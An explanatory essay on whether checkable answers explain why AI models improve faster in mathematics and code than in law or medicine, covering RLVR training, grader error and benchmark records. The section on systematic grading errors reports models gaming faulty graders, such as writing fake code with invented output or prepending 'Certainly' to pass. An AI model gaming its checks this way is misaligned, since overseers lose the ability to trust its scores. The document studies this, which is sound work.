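# Does answer verifiability explain why AI expertise grows unevenly across fields?

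## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that write text and are trained on very large collections of existing writing. Their abilities vary widely from field to field. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. A few months later, The Indian Express reported, a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, had coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness in 2024.

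One common explanation for AI's uneven expertise is that a machine can check an answer in mathematics or programming but cannot easily check a legal strategy or a course of treatment. Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably a person or a program can judge whether a proposed answer is right. The verifiability hypothesis claims that having checkable answers causes a field to gain more than judgment-heavy fields do, both when developers make models larger and when they train models against automatic checks.

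The hypothesis is causal, so a correlation is not enough to establish it. If it is right, then when two fields have equal amounts of written material, equal investment and equally complete test questions, and differ only in how easily answers can be checked, the field with easier checking should improve faster. Progress should also speed up in a field that lacked an easy, reliable way to check answers once someone builds one. Models do better in mathematics than in law, which fits the hypothesis but fits several other explanations equally well.

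### How training uses a check

Pretraining is the first stage of training a model. The model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a passage, and an optimization procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. "Scale" refers to the number of parameters and the amount of text and computation used. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, puts GPT-4 at about a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens of text. He credits much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining.

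In reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, the model produces an answer, receives a score, and is adjusted to score higher. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, an automatic check supplies the score. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program assesses which ones succeeded or made progress, and the training reinforces what the model did in those attempts. Researchers measure the effect by comparing the trained model with the base model, which is the model before that training.

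A grader is whatever scores a model's answers, in training or in testing. For a contest problem, it can be an answer key, a stored correct answer that a program compares with the model's final answer. For code it can be a suite of tests, and for a proof in a formal language it can be a proof checker. Where no such check exists, developers use people, or models that stand in for people. A reward model learns from people's preferences between answers and gives each new answer a numerical score. Another language model can also grade with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written by experts. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, distinguishes grading by programs from grading by models according to how closely each matches human judgment: a program with an answer key gives the same verdict as a human checker would, whereas a reward model approximates that verdict. So a developer can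 use a rubric to run reinforcement learning on clinical answers, but the check itself then requires judgment.

Pretraining uses no grader, and an essay on contract law supplies as many next tokens to learn from as a proof of the same length. The hypothesis therefore has a weaker mechanism for scale than for RLVR, and if checkable fields gained more from pretraining alone, graders could hardly be the reason. Scale can still help checkable fields indirectly, because reinforcement learning teaches a model little when it nearly always fails, and a larger base model will solve some hard problems at least occasionally. Ord notes that a pass-or-fail score carries the most information when the model succeeds half the time.

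Comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one also can't separate the effect of scale from that of RLVR, unless someone has tested the training stages separately. Ord wrote in October 2025 that developers had made little progress in scaling up pretraining since GPT-4 and had shifted their effort to reinforcement learning. But by July 2026, Wiblin was attributing a sudden jump in Anthropic's results, with its Mythos model, to new pretraining at a much larger size. He cites a rumor that the model has perhaps five times as many parameters as the previous generation.

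Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, whether for longer reasoning or for several attempts at the same question. Ord estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more training compute to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute.

### Verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known statement of the hypothesis. It begins by observing that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve and a moment to verify. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population.

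Wei's law is that the ease of training an AI system on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five criteria:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. A grader can check many solutions at once.
4. The score tracks the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
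5. The score is continuous, so that it can rank several solutions to one problem by quality.

Most tests of AI fail the fifth criterion because each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many questions produces a graded score.

Of the five, agreement is the hardest for law and medicine to meet. Inter-expert agreement is how often qualified people reach the same answer when they judge the same case independently. When it is low, a test's makers still have to choose a reference label, the expert judgment they treat as correct and score everyone else against. Checking a model's answer against that label is fast and scalable, since a program can do it in a microsecond, but experts can still dispute the label.

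Wei also argues that people can make a task more checkable by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a contest problem or test cases with ample coverage for code. Verifiability therefore depends partly on this preparation, which is harder in some fields than in others. Someone can write a thousand programming exercises with tests at a desk, but collecting a thousand treatment decisions with known outcomes requires a thousand patients and some years of waiting.

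Wei's evidence for the law is thin. He observes that most proposed benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he adds that a benchmark which fails the first four criteria would struggle to become popular. If so, the benchmarks mostly leave out the hard-to-check tasks needed to test whether AI improves more slowly on them. He also doesn't measure verifiability on any scale, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. The law does make testable predictions. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five criteria, and he expects a "jagged edge", with AI far more capable on verifiable tasks than on others.

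In *Verifiability*, published in November 2025, Karpathy applied a similar idea to jobs. He writes that people in the 1980s could forecast what computers would automate by asking whether someone could specify the task as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he asks whether the system can practice the task, meaning that it can start a new attempt, make a great many of them, and receive an automatic reward for each. AI has to improve at other tasks by generalizing from what it has learned elsewhere, or through weaker means such as imitation.

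Wei's list leaves out the ability to start again, which is a real constraint in professional work. A lawyer, for example, cannot argue the same trial ten thousand times before the same jury. Karpathy's version is also broader than Wei's because it extends from the ease of training to the automation of whole jobs, and a job can contain one checkable task among many that are not. His examples of verifiable tasks include the amount of time people spend watching videos, which shows that a measurable target need not have anything to do with expertise.

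### Formal reasoning and checkable answers

Formalizability is how far people can write a field's reasoning as explicit steps under fixed rules, as in a proof or a program. People discussing mathematics and code often confuse it with verifiability because contest mathematics has both properties, but other tasks have only one.

| | Cheap, reliable check | Costly or uncertain check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning follows fixed rules** | A contest mathematics problem with an answer key | A proof written in prose, with no key |
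| **Reasoning rests on judgment** | A multiple-choice medical exam item | A treatment plan or a negotiation strategy |

A contest problem's place in the table depends on its having an answer key. Kim argues that without a key, verifying an answer is almost as hard as finding it, because the checker has to reconstruct the derivation. A prose proof always has this difficulty. Its logic is formal in principle, but a specialist has to read it line by line or translate it into a language that a proof checker accepts.

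The medical exam item is the reverse case, because answering it may draw on years of clinical experience that nobody can reduce to rules, yet grading it only means comparing one letter with another. A field can therefore depend heavily on judgment and still have exams with answer keys, and a high score on such an exam is evidence only about the checkable part of the field. The examiners have already decided which facts matter and narrowed the possible answers to four or five. A doctor making a treatment plan has to do that work, may wait months for the result, and never learns how the same patient would have fared under a different plan.

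Some parts of mathematics also lack a check. In a July 2026 interview, which Wiblin (2026) summarizes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord distinguished proving a given statement from deciding which statements are interesting and from inventing new branches of mathematics. He said AI systems had not shown that they could invent new branches.

The table suggests a way to test whether checkability or formalizability drives progress. If checkability does, training should improve models about as much on medical exam items as on contest problems, and less on prose proofs. If formalizability does, they should improve more on the proofs than on the exam items. The test has to allow for guessing. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so the answer key rewards some bad reasoning, and by Wei's fourth criterion the exam item is a somewhat worse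 training task than a problem with a numerical answer.

### The dispute of mid-2026

In 2026, people began to disagree openly about how much the difference between fields matters for the future. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented the company's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The essay calls a stall in progress unlikely because every capability Anthropic can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". If that is true of capabilities in general, fields with checkable answers have no lasting advantage.

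The claim is based on large gains in performance. Claude, Anthropic's model, succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that the company's engineers gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

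Claude was the grader for both measures. In a separate set of 127 moments where the human's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. More important for the hypothesis, all of this work is software and AI research. In Anthropic's example of an open-ended task, an upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, found the one responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The request was vague, but the computer could still check the result. This evidence shows progress on poorly specified tasks, but it doesn't show whether models also improve on tasks whose results can't be checked. The essay also reports large remaining gaps in choosing goals, and says that more computation and data might not produce the judgment of a great researcher.

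Ord expects expertise to grow unevenly across fields. In the 2025 essay, he argues from how much a model can learn from each unit of computation. Late in pretraining, every token offers roughly 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or even a million for long tasks, to receive at most one bit. Ord infers that reinforcement learning greatly improves the skills that developers choose to train but produces little transfer, meaning improvement in fields that the training did not cover. He cites DeepMind's game-playing systems as evidence. Training on one Atari game usually made learning another harder, and an agent with superhuman skill at Go could not play tic-tac-toe against a child.

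Ord also expects progress from pretraining on human writing to at least slow in the human range, because there is no better technique left to copy, while reinforcement learning can take a model past that range. Together these claims imply that a field without a usable check will gain less and level off lower. In the 2026 interview, according to Wiblin's summary, Ord said that recent leaps were concentrated in tasks with verifiable rewards. A system that learned to run a café by reinforcement learning would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord also listed "assuming capabilities arrive together" among the common mistakes in forecasting AI.

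Ord acknowledges the weakness of the information argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, much of the text on the internet is of little use, and partial credit might yield more than one bit per attempt. He calls his inference about breadth a hypothesis, and experiments can settle whether training on mathematics and code helps in other fields.

Part of the disagreement comes from a missing measurement. Wiblin finds that models are clearly worse at messy tasks, such as managing a shop, than at well-defined ones, and are clearly improving at both. But he points out that no existing test can show whether the gap is widening or closing, because the two kinds of task have no common unit of measurement. A field that is far behind can still improve at the same rate as others, and can do so for years before it stops improving.

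### Rival explanations

Five other causes could produce the same uneven record, and each makes at least one prediction that the verifiability hypothesis does not.

- Models may do best where there is most text to learn from. The Indian Express notes that the internet records what people do online and comparatively little of what happens in the physical world. In that case more text should raise performance without any grader, and a checkable field with little written material should lag.
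- Companies may simply have spent more on code. Wiblin reports that they have worked on it more than on any other skill, partly because programmers are expensive and partly because better code speeds up the companies' own research. Progress should then follow the money, and a checkable field with no market should stand still.
- Models may lack facts. A knowledge-bound question is one that a model misses mainly for want of a fact, and a reasoning-bound question is one that it misses because it fails to combine facts it has. If legal and medical errors are mostly of the knowledge-bound kind, handing the model the right statute or guideline should close much of the gap, and reasoning practice should do little.
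- Models may lack context or perception. A doctor examines the patient, and a law-firm partner, to take one of Ord's examples, knows a culture and has lived through unusual situations. Models should then match experts on complete written cases and fall behind when they have to gather the information themselves, whether or not the final answer has a key.
- The tests may be at fault. Wrong or disputed reference labels hold down scores in judgment-heavy fields, and a field without a metric has no way to register a gain. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, which reports a 2026 restatement of Karpathy's view, describes the gains in code and mathematics as both larger and easier to measure. If measurement is the main cause, the gap should shrink once researchers correct the labels or have experts compare answers without knowing who wrote them.

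Spending, one of these causes, is itself partly a result of verifiability. Wiblin's first reason for the companies' heavy investment in code is that dense feedback makes training on it work well. A study that controlled for spending would therefore also remove part of the effect of verifiability.

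## Theory: why a checkable answer should make training easier

For RLVR, many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek popularized with its R1 model in 2025. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a contest problem has 408 as its answer key. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a GRPO update into four steps, which for this problem could go as follows:

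1. The model writes eight solutions, choosing words partly at random so that the solutions differ.
2. The grader gives a score of 1 to the two solutions that end in 408 and 0 to the other six.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score, 0.25, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, 0.43. This gives each solution its "advantage": +1.73 if it is correct and −0.58 if it is wrong.
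4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that each solution becomes more likely or less likely, in proportion to its advantage.

The adjustment applies to every token in a solution. Comparing final answers can't show which step helped, so a solution that reaches 408 through two mistakes that cancel out also gets +1.73.

The size of the advantage depends on how many of the eight solutions are correct:

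| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that such groups are common even when the grader is accurate. They make up fewer than 1% of groups when the model succeeds half the time, but when it succeeds 1% of the time, all eight solutions fail in 92% of groups. In Rad and colleagues' idealized model of training, the success rate p rises at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, so it rises about 130 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%.

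This arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject. A multiple-choice question about kidney disease produces the same scores and advantages as a contest problem. In theory, then, the benefit of training depends on the grader and the model's starting success rate. Whether a subject can be formalized matters only if it affects one of those.

### A grader that makes mistakes

Let α be the false-positive rate, the chance that the grader passes a wrong answer, and β the false-negative rate, the chance that it fails a correct one. Let p be the model's true success rate. Assume for now that errors strike at random, whatever the answer contains. The pass rate that the algorithm observes is then

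q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

A correct answer scores 1 − β on average. Subtracting the mean score q leaves

(1 − β) − q = (1 − p)(1 − α − β)

The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail score is √(q(1 − q)), so in a large group a correct answer's expected advantage is

(1 − p)(1 − α − β) / √(q(1 − q))

For a wrong answer, the same steps give −p(1 − α − β) / √(q(1 − q)). Both expressions contain the factor 1 − α − β, known in statistics as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often.

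When p = 0.5, a perfect grader gives q = 0.5, and a correct answer's advantage is 0.5/0.5 = 1.0. If the grader errs 20% of the time in each direction, q is still 0.5, but a correct answer's average advantage falls to 0.5 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.6. This is the average of +1 for the four in five correct answers graded correctly and −1 for the rest.

The same grader does more damage on hard problems. At p = 0.05, it cuts a correct answer's expected advantage from 4.36 to 1.35, leaving 31% of the original value, compared with 60% on easier problems. Wrong answers are so common at this level that they make up 19 of every 23 answers the grader passes. These false positives cause most of the loss. A grader whose only error is passing 40% of wrong answers cuts the advantage to 1.15, while one whose only error is failing 40% of correct answers cuts it to 3.34. Experiments show a smaller difference in the same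 direction. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' programming tests, with Youden's index at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most grading errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with a clean grader.

On multiple-choice exams, a lucky guess is a false positive if the aim is to train sound reasoning. If a model can reason its way to the answer of a four-option question in only 5% of attempts and guesses at random in the rest, more than 80% of the answers rewarded in training are lucky guesses.

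### Random and systematic errors

As long as α and β add up to less than 1, training with random checking errors still moves the model toward correct answers on average. Rad and colleagues conclude that such noise affects how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy. In their Python programming experiments, training improved the model when Youden's index (1 − α − β) was positive and made it worse when the index was negative.

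Other experiments partly support this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on short programming problems and sometimes reversed every score in a group. With up to 20% of groups reversed, average performance stayed within one percentage point of the result without reversals, although the 95% confidence interval at 20% included a loss of up to 2.9 points. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without reversals. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning. With a fixed training budget, slower learning also produces a weaker model.

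If developers know a checker's error rates, they can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests a correction that uses α, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, and β, the rate at which it rejects right ones. Subtracting α from each score and dividing by 1 − α − β makes the average score correct. In mathematics training with artificial errors, the correction brought results close to those from error-free rewards. But it assumes that errors don't depend on what the model writes.

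The effect of a systematic grading error depends on what the error rewards. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into the grader. One version passed any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code and then invent its output, and according to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean grader. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Once almost every answer passes, the groups of answers compared during training contain no differences in grade to learn from.

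Systematic false negatives did much less harm. When the grader rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving at arithmetic.

The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it produced a worse model. α is constant in the formula, but it climbs during training when the model can exploit a fault in the grader. In some of these runs it rose to nearly 1, which left Youden's index close to zero or below.

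Wei's fourth criterion, that a score should track quality closely, must therefore still hold after training has pushed a model toward answers that score well. Mathematics meets this standard fairly well. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers pass a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99% of the time. The checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of notation, but this does less harm than passing wrong ones. Test suites for code are weaker. A program searching for loopholes found a faulty fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark. Even a proof checker certifies only the formal statement it receives, which may not express the problem its author had in mind.

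Language models used as graders tend to err by accepting wrong answers, and some have accepted a single colon as an answer. It takes experiments to determine how much these errors matter when the models apply rubrics in medicine and law, and how much noise disagreement among experts adds.

### The gap between generating and verifying

The argument so far assumes a good grader exists. Whether someone can build one without first solving every problem depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this. A model writes 128 answers to each question and scores them, and the researchers discard those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of the full set. If 40% of all the answers are right and 50% of the remaining ones are, the gap is 10 points.

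On factual trivia, the gap was under one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest model raised its accuracy from 9% to 26% by filtering its own answers. A model about a tenth the size gained nothing, even though it could check against the same rules. So a puzzle that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

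In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 37 models and nine sets of questions, and let models check each other's work as well as their own. They measured the gain from checking by subtracting the solver's ordinary accuracy from the share of checker-accepted answers that were correct. The gains were largest in school mathematics, contest mathematics, sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT. They were smaller for questions on social science, natural science and common knowledge, because checking such an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. For example, someone who doesn't know which drug treats a disease cannot confirm that a proposed drug is right.

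Matrix multiplication follows fixed rules throughout, but it was not among the four tasks with large gains. Formal reasoning alone doesn't make an answer easier for a model to check.

The claim about recalled facts needs some qualification, because a model can find a fact easier to recognize than to recall if it has met the fact only a few times. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could supply the fact, though the difference usually shrank with enough exposure. When the researchers then trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A model grading answers about an amended statute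 could make the same mistake.

An answer key removes the need for a knowledgeable checker, but even with a perfect key, RLVR should help less on questions that depend on knowing a fact. A model that lacks the fact will usually fail all eight attempts and learn nothing from them. If it guesses the fact by luck, training can reinforce it, but only slowly.

### Why checking is not always easier

Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts. Multiplying two large primes takes a moment, but confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes may require factoring it. Much professional work is also harder to check than to produce. A lawyer can draft a contract in an afternoon, but confirming that it has no exploitable loophole means considering every way a hostile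 party might read it.

One answer is that a checker doesn't have to judge every possible case. It can require a program that obviously halts, or a contract with an explanation of each clause, and send back anything too obscure to judge. A second model can also search for flaws, and confirming a specific flaw is usually much easier than finding it. This works well for showing that something is wrong. But a contract's quality depends on the absence of flaws, and a search that finds none doesn't establish that there are none.

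Optimization makes the difficulty worse because training favors whatever the checker passes, including flaws it cannot detect. Song and colleagues found that when the checker stayed the same and the model writing the answers got stronger, filtering helped less because the remaining errors were harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi report a larger effect for a model grading without an answer key, which rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning, so it is indirect evidence about training. An answer key for a contest problem doesn't weaken in this way. If the correct answer is 408, any other answer is marked wrong, however persuasive the solution.

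### Does RLVR add ability?

Researchers also dispute whether training with a good grader teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, this is ordinary accuracy, while hundreds of attempts show which problems the model can solve at all. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

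The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR concentrates a model on solutions it could already produce and makes it lose some rarer ones. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

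A model with hundreds of attempts may hit a numerical answer by accident, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard school problems that it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found the pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

Rad and colleagues' theory implies the same limit. In their equations, a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero, because no correct answer ever appears for training to reinforce. But the equations treat each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on easier problems can raise its chance of solving a harder one above zero. Training on the harder problem can then begin. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that reinforcement learning with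 a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can extend reasoning beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues also limited their conclusion to the methods of early 2025, and suggested that more training and longer interaction with an environment might change the result.

A model's test score can rise even when its training rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random scores raised a Qwen mathematics model's accuracy on a standard test by 21.4 points, while correct scores raised it by 29.1. Youden's index is zero for a random grader, so the simple theory predicts no systematic gain. The effect was small or negative in other model families and mostly disappeared on a newer test. The model may have seen the standard test during pretraining, since it could complete more than half of the problems from their first 60%. Alternatively, the training algorithm's limit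 on large updates may have amplified habits the model already had. Researchers have not settled the cause, but that model's gains on that test are poor evidence that checking caused the improvement.

Even if RLVR only makes existing skills reliable, as the more modest account holds, checkable fields have a practical advantage. Raising a model's chance of solving a problem from 1% to 70% adds no new ability by Yue and colleagues' measure, but it turns an unusable system into a useful one. The accounts differ on how long the advantage should last. On the modest account, progress in a checkable field should stall once the model solves in one attempt most of what its base model could solve in many. Further gains would then have to come from better pretraining, distillation or some other source of new solutions.

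### The missing mechanism for scale

Pretraining uses no grader, so for scale to favor checkable fields, checking must affect pretraining by some other route.

Checkable answers let developers filter synthetic data, meaning training text that models write themselves. A developer can have a model write a hundred solutions to each of a million mathematics problems, keep the solutions whose answers match the answer key, and add them to the next model's pretraining text. The next model still learns by predicting tokens, but the answers in those solutions have been checked. Song and colleagues note that developers already use synthetic data in pretraining, that models trained on their own unfiltered output can get worse, and that a reliable verifier shows promise in preventing this. A legal publisher could generate a million contract analyses just as quickly, but it would have no comparable way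 to discard the bad ones.

Larger models may also be better at checking their own work. Song and colleagues measured the gap as a share of the improvement still available. On mathematics, it grew steadily with pretraining computation under some methods of checking, but on trivia it stayed near zero at every model size they tested. Larger models could therefore produce better-filtered training data for mathematics without getting better at filtering their factual answers.

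This route has limits. When the researchers repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Lu and colleagues later found that newer models trained to reason gained very little from checking their finished answers. They suggest that such models already do much of this checking while they write. Qwen3 models stopped to check their work partway through 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for older Qwen2.5 models.

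Neither study measures how much filtered text contributes to the lead that large models have in mathematics and code. Davidson and colleagues point out that companies disclose little about how they train their leading models, so outsiders can't easily work it out. A direct test would be to pretrain models of several sizes on human writing alone, and a matching set on the same writing plus checked synthetic solutions. If the advantage of checkable fields grew with model size only in the second set, filtering would explain the effect of scale. If it grew equally in both, the cause would be something else, perhaps the amount or regularity of the human text.

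## Benchmark records: have checkable fields gained more?

Companies publish benchmark scores with almost every model they release. If the verifiability hypothesis is right, each new generation should have gained more on tests in checkable fields than on tests in fields that rely on judgment. The difference should also have widened once developers began training against automatic checks on a large scale.

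### OpenAI's first reasoning model

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o, an earlier model. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 74.4%. In simulated programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, while GPT-4o reached the 11th. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that include law and medicine, accuracy rose only from 88.0% to 90.8%, although o1 improved in 54 of the subjects.

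OpenAI also had human trainers choose between unlabeled answers from GPT-4o and from o1-preview, an early version of o1. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks. This comparison needs no answer key, so it is some evidence that the uneven improvement is real and not just a product of easier measurement. But preferences reflect style as well as correctness, and a trainer may not recognize the better legal argument.

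The post doesn't identify o1's base model, and OpenAI mostly ran o1 with the maximum test-time compute. The gains therefore reflect both training and longer reasoning.

An automatic check can also raise a score without further training. OpenAI entered a version of o1, given extra training in programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students. The model scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, because the contest's grader picked out the programs that worked. A model advising a patient has no such grader to filter its answers.

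### How the scale decides the answer

Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% on a law test and from 90% to 96% on a mathematics test. The model has gained 15 percentage points in law and 6 in mathematics, so by that measure it seems to be improving faster in law.

Another way to measure progress is by the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. In law, the odds go from 1.5 to 3, so they double. In mathematics they go from 9 to 24, which multiplies them by 2.7. Taking natural logarithms turns these factors into differences:

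- Law: ln(3) − ln(1.5) = 0.69
- Mathematics: ln(24) − ln(9) = 0.98

Measured in log-odds, mathematics is improving faster.

Percentage points are useful to someone who wants to know how many more questions in a hundred the model now gets right. A researcher who thinks of ability as rising steadily while the score flattens out near 100% would do better with log-odds. But log-odds are calculated as if a perfect model would score 100%. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and log-odds understate progress near that limit.

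On both scales, o1's largest gains over GPT-4o were in mathematics:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 | 3.34 |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 | 2.49 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 2.17 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 0.34 |
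| MMLU (57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 | 0.30 |

The size of the differences still depends on the scale. MMLU gained about a third as many percentage points as GPQA biology, but almost as much in log-odds.

GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, so a program can check answers equally easily in all three subjects. The ease of checking test answers therefore can't explain why physics scores gained twice as much as chemistry scores in log-odds, and six times as much as biology scores. Physics questions may involve more of the calculation that o1 had practiced in mathematics, while biology questions may more often depend on knowledge. Or OpenAI may have had more physics problems with answer keys to train on, in which case verifiability would still be part of the explanation.

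The biology figure is unreliable because the biology set may have only 19 questions. When OpenAI took each model's most common answer from 64 attempts, GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 scored 63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4% in biology, which match 12, 14 and 13 right answers out of 19. With a set that small, a gain of 7.6 points would be between one and two questions. The difference between physics and chemistry is more reliable, because the same arithmetic implies about 90 questions in each.

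### Exams near the ceiling

AI models have scored well on medical exams with answer keys. MedQA consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on it, about 19 points more than its predecessor, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026). Researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin later gave 500 of the questions to newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%, GPT-5.2 94.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 90.2% (TechTarget, *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*). In September 2026, the medical AI company OpenEvidence claimed the first score of 100% (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

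There is less benchmark data for law. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI unhobbles o1 epitomizing the relentless pace of AI progress* tracks OpenAI's models on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. GPT-3.5 scored around the 40th percentile of human test-takers in 2022, GPT-4 around the 88th in 2023, and o1 probably in the 98th or 99th in 2024. Most of that rise came before OpenAI had released a reasoning model, so training o1 against automatic checks can't explain it. However, the LSAT tests reading and logical argument, and doing well requires no knowledge of law.

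These records fit the hypothesis if verifiability is judged by question rather than by field. Medical exam questions have answer keys, and models now answer them about as well as they answer graduate-level science questions. But the large amount of pretraining text from medical textbooks could also explain these records, even if graded answers played no role.

A test on which systems already score near the maximum can't measure much further progress and can hide large differences between them. In the NYU and Texas study, Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence's product by 0.6 points on MedQA. On 500 open-ended items from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, the difference was 14.4 points.

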